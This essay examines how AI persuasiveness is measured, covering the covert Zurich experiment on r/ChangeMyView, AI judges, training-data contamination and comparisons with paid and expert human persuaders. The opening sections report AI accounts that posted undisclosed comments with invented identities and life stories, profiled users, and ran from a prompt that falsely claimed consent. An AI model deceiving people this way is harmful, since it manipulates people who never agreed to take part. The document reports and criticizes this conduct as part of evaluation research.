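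Speed might also have helped the AI, since early replies win more deltas and it usually answered within minutes. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, but they give no figures. Older data suggest they are right about the two stronger conditions. Tan and colleagues found that the first challengers had a threefold advantage. Tripling the human rate to match gives about 8%, which is close to the fine-tuned model's rate but less than half the rate of the two stronger conditions.

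### Invented lives

Many of the AI comments relied on invented personal experiences. One account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes a prompt prepared for the study. The prompt prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

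After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, in 42.9% of these comments, appealed to first-hand experience in 64.7%, and cited an outside source, such as a study or a law, in three quarters. Earlier research on the same forum had found that most human counterarguments contain no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies from the same threads.

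Willison argues that the experiment may only show that debaters, human or machine, who can invent a life story beat those who stick to the truth. This is a serious objection to any claim that AI writes better arguments. Some human commenters surely lie as well, but nobody knows how many. The objection matters less for estimating risk, since someone running an influence campaign would have no reason to be honest. The right human baseline for estimating risk would be people who were also free to make things up.

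The archive doesn't label the comments by condition, so it can't show whether the personalized AI used false identities more often than the generic one. Jaidka and Ahmed also studied only the text and did not test whether comments with invented experiences won more deltas.

### The other delta rate

The researchers also reported that, over the whole project, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is a rate of 7.7%, less than half the 17% and 18% rates in the draft.

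The two figures have different denominators. The draft counts one observation for each of the 478 posts that stayed online, whereas the totals count every comment, including those on posts that later disappeared and probably some follow-up replies. The totals may also include comments that hardly anyone saw, since Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 original accounts within two weeks, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The draft also describes the experiment as ongoing, so the totals could include later comments.

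If about 70 of the 137 deltas came from the 478 posts, the other 1,300 or so comments won about 67, a rate of roughly 5%. So the AI did much better on the posts in the analysis than elsewhere. Hidden accounts could be an innocent explanation, but it could also be that some posters deleted their threads without changing their minds. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

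### Consent and the withdrawn draft

None of the users had agreed to take part. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. The moderators informed users on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). In that post, they objected to the false identities and the profiling, and reported that they had filed an ethics complaint and asked that the research not be published. They also wrote that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

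Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The article also quotes the profiling prompt, which contained the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

Before the study, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. It first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they later apologized. By then the university was arguing that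 the researchers were responsible for the project, because the leader had left before it began.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, called the Reddit experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That approach is clearly more ethical, but it requires someone other than the original poster to judge whether a new reply would have worked.

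### Can an AI judge stand in for the poster?

An AI judge is the cheapest substitute for the original poster, and the Zurich team used one to choose its drafts. But in August 2026, Chen and colleagues told each of eight models to play the original poster and decide whether a reply had changed its view. The models did only slightly better than guessing at telling which replies in 3,016 pairs had won a delta.

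Cohen's kappa between the AI judges and the original posters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so an evaluator who checks one AI judge against another could become confident in a shared mistake.

The instructions also had a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 80% of the replies. As an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction, it accepted about 20% of the same replies. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. The share of arguments that an AI judge calls persuasive therefore means little by itself.

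Posters and models both favoured long replies and replies with links. But posters responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, and too little to emotional appeals. Replies relying on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average, though there were only about 60 such replies.

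If the Zurich team's judge also gave higher scores for credibility, it may have favoured drafts with an invented career or a painful past. Even a judge that is right only 59% of the time, like the best one in Chen and colleagues' study, would roughly double the odds of success by picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, if its scores follow a bell curve. That would raise a delta rate of 10% to about 18%. The real gain was probably smaller, because 16 drafts from the same few models differ less than replies by different people.

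These results don't show that human raters would do better, because Chen and colleagues did not ask any people to judge the pairs. Some of the disagreement must also come from the deltas themselves. Predicting persuasion is hard for people too. In a pilot by Tan and colleagues, people who read pairs of original posts did no better than chance at guessing which author would change their mind. *Change My View?* used two Llama models to forecast whether unfinished discussions would lead to a delta. Even after the forecasts were adjusted using past results, both models did slightly worse than a simple reference forecast.

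An evaluator who plans to use human or AI raters could first test them on old threads in which the posters' decisions are known. If the raters can't tell which replies changed the poster's mind, a high score from them is poor evidence that a model's reply would have done so.

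## Have the models already read the threads?

Old r/ChangeMyView threads are useful to evaluators because anyone can look up which replies changed someone's mind. Since the threads are public, the model being tested may have been trained on them.

Contamination is the presence of test material, or discussion of it, in a model's training data or search results. The most obvious case is a model trained on the thread it has to answer. A model may also have learned from thousands of other threads what kinds of replies tend to win on the forum, which is partly a leak and partly a genuine skill. The human baseline has a similar problem, because AI may have written some of the "human" replies in recent threads.

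### Who has Reddit's text

In February 2024, Reddit announced a licensing deal with Google worth $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* says Google gained access to Reddit's Data API, a live feed of the site's content, which it would "display, train on, and otherwise use."

OpenAI and Reddit followed with their own deal in May 2024. Their joint announcement, which OpenAI (2024) republished, describes the same live access but doesn't mention training. Fortune (2024) reported that the deal lets OpenAI train its systems on Reddit's data.

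The companies already had a lot of Reddit text before these deals. Fortune noted that Reddit had long been a popular source of training data, including for OpenAI, and Google wrote that the partnership did not change its existing use of public web pages for training. Anyone can also get Reddit text in bulk. Pushshift, an archive popular with researchers, holds an exhaustive collection of public discussions up to December 2023, according to *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025). The r/ChangeMyView corpus that Tan and colleagues described in 2016 is also public.

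It isn't clear whether the ChangeMyView test drew on OpenAI's licence. In the deep research system card, OpenAI wrote only that it used "existing human data" from the forum, and the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that this data was a downloaded copy. The source of the test posts matters less for contamination than whether OpenAI kept them out of its training data. In the card, OpenAI calls this step important in general, but doesn't say whether it did this for ChangeMyView.

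### A leak without an answer key

On a mathematics test, a model that has memorized the answers gets full marks. A persuasion test has no single right answer, so having the thread in the training data helps less directly, but the model could still reuse the best human argument in the thread or borrow its facts and examples.

A model that had read a thread could also use what the poster later conceded. Posters explain the deltas they award, so these concessions are the closest thing a thread has to an answer key. In the thread about teachers' pay, the model could open by suggesting higher pay for all teachers, an argument the people replying had to find for themselves.

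OpenAI's raters did not see the poster's later concessions, so knowing what persuaded the poster would help a model only if the same argument appealed to the raters.

Neither OpenAI nor Dönmez and Falenska reported testing whether their models had memorized the threads. Two other results suggest that models haven't memorized them well. Chen and colleagues showed eight models replies from the 2016 corpus, which had been public for a decade. The models scored 54 to 59%, and they should have scored far higher if they had memorized which replies won deltas. But a model can memorize an argument without memorizing that it won, and the instruction to play the poster may have made the models less likely to use what they had memorized.

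The other result is from *I understand your perspective*, where nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in its title. Expressing trust was one of the rarest features of the human comments that had won deltas. The odds that a reply conveyed knowledge were also 47% lower for the models than for the winning comments. The models were evidently not reciting the winning comments, though they could have restated remembered arguments in their own style.

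Remembering even some of the threads could change a model's percentile. Suppose a model had read half of the test threads and won 90% of its comparisons on those. An overall score of 82% would mean it won only 74% on the other half.

### How OpenAI labelled its other tests

OpenAI's deep research system card has a separate section on contamination, because an agent that browses the web can look up answers during a test. OpenAI warned that any public information, including online discussions that only give hints, could inflate a score.

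Finding published solutions substantially raised the scores of OpenAI's deep research agent on hacking competition challenges. The agent had to find a secret string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and in many attempts it found published solutions to the same challenge. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions, the success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional-level challenges and from 56.8% to 39% on college-level ones. The remaining performance was statistically indistinguishable from the agent's performance without browsing.

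OpenAI also labelled its biology tests one by one and compared scores with and without browsing.

| Test | OpenAI's label | Gain from browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Uncontaminated | Some, from useful background information |
| Tacit knowledge of biology | Uncontaminated | 4 points |
| Lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | Contaminated | 2 points |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | Contaminated | 3 points |
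| Mistakes in lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Some risk | About 1 point |
| ChangeMyView | None | Not reported |

OpenAI called BioLP-Bench and WMDP contaminated simply because they were published benchmarks. By that standard, the ChangeMyView test should be called contaminated too, since the posts and the human replies are on a public website. The card also doesn't make clear whether deep research could browse while it wrote its replies, although OpenAI specified that browsing was off for the two automated persuasion games in the same section.

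If deep research could browse, it could have found the original thread and read the comment that won the delta. Its score fell in the same 80 to 90 range as o1's, so there is no sign that this helped much, though a moderate gain could fit within that range.

Comparing a model's results with and without browsing also can't show what it learned in training, because it has the same memory in both conditions. The small gains on the biology tests are good evidence that the agent wasn't looking up the answers, but they don't show whether it had seen them before.

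### Learning the forum

A model that was not trained on a particular thread may still have learned a lot about the forum. Many opinions probably come up often on r/ChangeMyView, so a new post about shoes in the house may repeat several older ones. The model may also have learned how people on Reddit write.

Bouleimen and colleagues took Reddit conversations from December 2023, after the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and had the two models write replacement comments of about the same length. Participants then saw a real and an artificial conversation side by side and had to pick the human one. They picked correctly 61% of the time overall, with 66% accuracy for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama 3.

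The researchers suggest that Llama 3 may have done better than GPT-4o because Meta, which runs social networks, probably trained it on social media conversations. They didn't test this explanation, and another possibility is that GPT-4o has a more polished style. The models could often pass for Reddit users even though they had not trained on these conversations.

Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. Regular human commenters have also read hundreds of threads, and nobody would disqualify them for it. Knowledge of Reddit is part of the ability to argue there, so it belongs in a test of how well a model would do on the site. But if the percentile is meant to describe persuasion in general, that knowledge gives the model an advantage it might not have with voters or customers.

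The advantage of having read the threads may be small. In the Zurich experiment, the model fine-tuned on winning comments earned deltas only about half as often as the others. An evaluator could measure the advantage directly by testing the same models on opinions from people who don't use the forum.

### How many of the "human" replies are AI-written?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Estimates for Reddit are much lower. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, puts the share at around 5% and gives volunteer moderators part of the credit.

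Replies seem to contain less AI text than posts do. The detection company Pangram found that 98% of Reddit replies were human-written, while standalone posts contained AI text far more often, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. 404 Media reports that the company analysed about a million posts of at least 50 words from five platforms. The posts came from the browsing of people who had installed Pangram's detector and agreed to share their results, and these people may not read the same threads as everyone else.

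The most detailed figures for individual subreddits are older. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran an AI-text detector on 9 million long comments written between 2022 and 2024 in 51 subreddits. They placed r/ChangeMyView in a group of five discussion forums, and this group had the lowest rates of AI text. The monthly share on r/ChangeMyView never exceeded 1.28%, the group's highest, which was recorded on r/politics.

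The highest share anywhere was 8.46%, on r/teenagers in February 2023. That figure looks unreliable, because the detector had flagged some comments there even before ChatGPT came out, and many of the flagged comments were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute the early ones to older text generators, but it seems at least as likely that teenagers wrote them.

### What the detectors get wrong

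When only a few percent of replies are AI-written, even a small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as AI-written only if their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave it a probability of at least 99%. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that, on a different collection of texts, the same detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of human writing at the 95% threshold and 23.2% at 50%. If the rates on Reddit are similar, much of the increase from lowering the threshold could be false alarms.

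Pangram's detector appears to be better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release and found very few false alarms for the label "AI", but many more when the label "mixed" was also counted. Pew Research Center found that two versions of Pangram classified 4% of web pages differently. That is twice the share of Reddit replies that Pangram attributed to AI, though the difference between versions would probably be smaller on text that is nearly all human.

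Short comments are harder to classify as human or AI-written. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that its detectors could separate the two in Reddit posts, but only partly in comments. Its researchers declined to estimate what share of Reddit posts was AI-written.

Evaluators can correct for false alarms by running the detector on replies from before 2022, when almost none were AI-written. Let q be the share of recent replies that the detector flags, f the share of old replies that it flags, and s the share of AI-written replies that it catches. The true share of AI-written replies, p, is then:

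p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 80% of AI text and flags 3% of this year's replies and 1.5% of those from 2021, the true share of AI-written replies this year is about 1.9%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of pages.

The formula corrects the total but can't show which replies to remove. An evaluator who deletes every flagged reply will also delete some human ones, and more from some groups of people than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others.

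### How much AI-written replies change the score

A few AI-written replies hardly change a model's score if the evaluator samples replies at random. Suppose a model beats human replies 82% of the time and AI-written ones 50% of the time. Its score falls to 81.4% if 2% of the "human" replies are AI-written, and to 80.4% if 5% are.

The effect is larger if the evaluator keeps only successful replies. In the Zurich experiment, 16.8% of generic AI comments and 2.7% of human replies earned deltas. At those rates, if AI wrote 2% of a forum's replies, it would have written about 11% of the successful ones. That share is probably too high, since few users have a system like the Zurich team's. If AI replies instead earned deltas at the 7.7% rate for all the Zurich comments, the share would be between 5 and 6%.

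A sample of winning replies from the months of the experiment could include some of the Zurich comments. An evaluator can remove these because the accounts are known, but can't remove AI-written replies from users who never admitted to using AI.

Choosing replies by votes carries a similar risk. La Cava and colleagues compared the vote scores of AI-written and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The AI-written comments scored consistently higher in 25 combinations and lower in one, while the other 76 showed no consistent difference. Ten of the 25 were from r/relationship_advice, where van Nuenen took top-voted replies in late 2025 and early 2026. AI may therefore have written a larger share of those replies than of the subreddit's replies in general. However, La Cava and colleagues did not account for topic, so the AI-written comments may just have been in more popular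 threads.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest way to avoid memorised threads is to use new ones. Krishnappa and colleagues collected r/AskReddit questions from September 2025, at least nine months after the training cutoffs of the five models they tested. Three of the models had no disclosed cutoff, so they used the release date as the latest possible one. They call the dataset "contamination-free", which is fair if it means only that the models had not memorised those threads.

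They also call the replies authentic but don't describe any check for AI authorship. Such a check would be difficult because the median reply has 17 words and Pangram's analysis left out texts under 50 words.

An earlier version of the project, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), used AI summaries of the replies to each question as the reference answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the summaries and was also one of the models tested, which the researchers acknowledged could bias the results. The later version uses the replies themselves.

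A model released in 2026 may well have trained on text from September 2025, so an evaluator who relies on new threads has to keep collecting them and can no longer compare all models on the same ones. An agent with web access can also read a thread on the day it appears, unless the evaluator blocks Reddit and any site that copies it.

Models may have already trained on old threads. Dönmez and Falenska used the 2016 corpus partly because they could be certain that no language model had written any of the replies. But all three of their models came out years later, and the limitations section of *I understand your perspective* doesn't discuss whether the models had trained on the corpus.

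Evaluators could briefly avoid both problems. The physicians in the r/AskDocs study by Ayers and colleagues wrote their replies in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and probably after its training data ended. Current models have later cutoffs, so threads from that month no longer have this advantage.

Evaluators can also rewrite old posts so that the model doesn't recognise them. Changing only the wording may not be enough, because the model can still recognise the opinion and recall the arguments against it. If the evaluator changes the opinion, say from taking off shoes to putting phones in a basket, the old human replies no longer fit and someone has to write new ones. Rewriting is more useful as a check. If a model does clearly better on the original posts than on reworded versions, and the raters see the same wording each time, memory is a likely reason.

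Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on threads from before and after its training cutoff. Lower scores on the later threads suggest that memory helped with the earlier ones, but they could also mean that AI wrote more of the later replies and made them harder to beat. Testing an older model, whose cutoff precedes both sets of threads, helps to separate these explanations because memory can't account for a drop in its scores.

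| Model | 2024 threads | 2026 threads | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Older model | 78% | 76% | 2 points |

Both models are compared with the same human replies, so the older model's drop gives a rough estimate of how much harder those replies became to beat. The newer model's drop is three points larger, probably because it could no longer rely on its memory of the threads.

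This design needs many ratings. With 500 independent comparisons per period, chance alone could produce a drop of about five points in a single model's score, and the difference between two models' drops is usually noisier. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings for its whole test, so it would probably have needed several times as many to detect a three-point effect.

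## Does the verdict change when the humans are paid, selected or trained?

In August and September 2024, OpenAI published two comparisons of GPT-4o with human writers that give very different impressions. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons. A month later, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies in the first ChangeMyView results, and by December OpenAI placed it between the 80th and 90th.

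The two tests differed in more than who wrote the human text, so they don't establish that professional writers would also rank around the 80th percentile of Reddit replies, though that may be true. In the first, OpenAI measured how far an article or chatbot moved participants' own opinions on political topics. In the second, raters graded how persuasive a reply to someone else's post looked. Some of the twelve comparisons also seem to have set a chatbot, which can answer objections, against a fixed article. By December, OpenAI was testing a newer version of GPT-4o.

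GPT-4o may also have been worse than the professionals rather than equal to them. The card doesn't give effect sizes for text, or specify whether "exceeded" in three cases means any lead or a statistically significant one. If any lead counts, two equally persuasive sides would win about six comparisons each, and GPT-4o would win three or fewer only 7% of the time.

GPT-4o was less persuasive than humans in speech. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Talking to the model shifted opinions 65% as much as talking to a person, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings.

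### Paying ordinary people

Recruiting writers and offering them money is the simplest way to raise a human baseline. Anthropic did this in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), which used 56 claims about fairly new policy issues, such as the ethics of space exploration. For each claim, three participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words supporting it, and Anthropic promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Its Claude models wrote arguments of the same length.

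Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated their support again. An argument's score was the average change among three readers. As a control, Anthropic also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these barely changed their ratings. The human arguments scored highest on average, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was not statistically significant.

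The human and model texts were of equal length, which removed one of the usual differences between models and forum writers. The scoring may have favoured the humans slightly, because Anthropic averaged each model's results over four prompts, so the weakest prompt counted as much as the best. But a bonus for the top author does little to encourage a writer who doesn't expect to win. Anthropic also cautioned that the writers were not experts in persuasion.

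Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tied pay more closely to results. They randomly assigned 1,242 online participants to be quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted live with a partner who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer.

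| Answer the persuader argued for | Chose it with Claude | Chose it with a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did.

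These results can also be expressed like OpenAI's ChangeMyView score. If compliance follows a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a random quiz taker paired with Claude complied more often than one paired with a human. This figure isn't directly comparable to o3-mini's 82%, because the two come from different kinds of variation. Some quiz takers went along with almost anyone and others with almost no one, which pushes the result towards 50% even if one persuader is clearly better.

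The paid participants averaged only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The rules also banned web searches, so someone arguing about an unfamiliar fact had little to add, whereas Claude could use what it had learned in training.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders' effectiveness didn't change. Quiz takers who confidently stuck to the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one became less willing to follow Claude afterwards. A test in which each rater sees only one reply can't detect this loss of trust.

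Whether AI beat paid humans in this setting could depend on the choice of model. In a follow-up experiment, a different model, DeepSeek v3, had no statistically significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

### Tournament winners, canvassers and debating champions

Neither Anthropic nor Liu and colleagues selected people for their skill, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, posted the study in June 2026 and later narrowed its title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

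In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, usually for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI partners were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to persuade mainly by giving information. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control conversation.

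| Human group | Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; the same prizes; about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
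| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 extra per conversation; 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | As above, with about £10 extra per conversation and 16 paid hours of preparation in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners came from a four-round contest with 1,154 entrants, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for.

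For the coached group, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a training tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written.

Better humans halved the AI's lead but did not remove it. AI moved opinions about 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did, and about 1.4 times as far as the coached debaters. The benefit of coaching itself is uncertain. The debaters' own effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters with the AI in the same experiment each time. (The table's 4.6 for uncoached debaters comes from an analysis that pools experiments.)

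The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, but this doesn't prove that experience doesn't help. The canvassers' skill may lie in speaking rather than typing. Unlike the tournament winners, they also had no practice conversations and earned no bonus for each conversation, although they could win a prize.

Reporting the AI's result as a percentile of people would have hidden the difference between these groups. Individuals within a group differed very little in persuasiveness once the researchers allowed for chance. The standard deviation was about 0.7 points in their pooled estimate, so anyone two points above the average would outrank about 99.8% of the group. The researchers calculated that fewer than one in 1,000 new recruits to any of the lay or debater groups would beat the AI. The AI was therefore above the 99.9th percentile of both random laypeople and coached champions,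 even though its lead over the laypeople was twice its lead over the champions.

The small variation also suggests that preparation mattered at least as much as selection. If random laypeople vary by 0.7 points, perfectly selecting the best tenth would raise their average by only about 1.2 points. The tournament winners beat random laypeople by 2.5 points, so practice and better incentives probably account for much of the remaining 1.3 points.

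### When the AI had to type like a person

The most useful experiment changed the AI instead of the people. Human debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to roughly match the human debaters' message length and response time.

Models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day:

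ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here ℓ is the new target, E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the data. The next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. The method matched average length but not the length of each message.

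With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points. Because the researchers assigned participants to the two versions at random, this is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how quickly.

The extra text probably helped because it contained more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Participants who talked to the restricted version rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them were also lower, but by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness, with an R² of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect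 fit). Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker fit (0.75), so false claims appear to have helped as well.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. They matched the restricted AI with well under half as many claims, so each of their claims may have had more effect. The experiment also limited speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

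Whether these limits make the comparison fairer depends on what an evaluator wants to know. They are appropriate for testing whether AI chooses or words its arguments better than a champion debater, and it seems that it doesn't, or not by much. But a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the limits make it harder to measure how persuasive such a chatbot could be. An operation posing as ordinary people would have a reason, since instant replies of 300 words would expose it. Participants did rate the restricted AI as more humanlike.

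An evaluator could also remove some of the limits on people. In these experiments, nobody could paste text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers had good reasons for these limits. Pasting, for example, would have let people use AI-written text. But a professional team might keep a file of prepared answers, and we can't tell from the study whether this would have closed the gap.

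On a forum, speed gives a writer less of an advantage because readers can't tell whether a reply took a second or an hour, but length could still matter a great deal. If OpenAI had also tested its models with replies of typical Reddit length, the results could have shown how much of the ChangeMyView score came from writing more.

### What the forum score could not have shown

Models now beat experts as well as ordinary forum users, at least in text conversations with strangers. OpenAI's ChangeMyView scores were consistent with this result but were not evidence for it. GPT-4o scored about 80 against Reddit replies when OpenAI's own test found no overall advantage over professional writers. Concluding from the forum score that GPT-4o could beat professionals would have been wrong, or at least premature.

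The change between 2024 and 2026 reflects a different test format as well as better models. Hackenburg and colleagues tested live conversation, while Anthropic and the ChangeMyView test used single pieces of writing. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study with more than 42,000 British participants in which AI conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than fixed messages. Some of the AI's advantage over the debaters may therefore come from live conversation, which the forum test left out and which suits a fast writer with a large store of facts.

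### Small donations and short-lived opinions

People give up nothing when they change a number on a survey, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether they would give up money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023.

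Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Linch (2026) reasonably objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people may behave differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. The firm's past campaigns for the charity had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, far more than anyone could give in the experiment. The result shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they report thinking, but it is little evidence of whether AI would win larger or regular donations.

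Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

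### Does winning in a study mean influence in the world?

Several writers argued in late 2026 that such studies exaggerate AI's influence because participants have already agreed to pay attention. Tadepalli (2026) looked for that influence in that year's US midterm elections in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

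This is weak evidence about the ability Hackenburg and colleagues measured. An advertisement can't answer a voter's objections, and many other things could have caused the polling error. Any voters the advertisements persuaded early would also have shown up in the polls already.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant, because campaigns were using chatbots to hold the kind of conversation that works in studies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one such campaign, by a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia. Tadepalli cites figures from another campaign, in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot.

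If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in the expert study, the average shift among targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. But a chatbot can partly make up for the low response rate by talking to more people. CBS News reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. At the same response rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would have 17,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take human volunteers nearly 4,000 hours.

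Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. The report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and covers only operations that OpenAI caught.

Better evidence comes from Kalla's field experiment, where eight weeks of quiet persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The experiment tested only one economic policy and one chatbot, but it suggests that a large part of the difficulty in persuading people is getting them into the conversation.

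Based on the experiments and real-world evidence, Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between a typical person's and a typical professional's. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than text conversation, including building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. AI could therefore beat debating champions in a 14-minute chat and still fall short of a good diplomat or salesperson at work.

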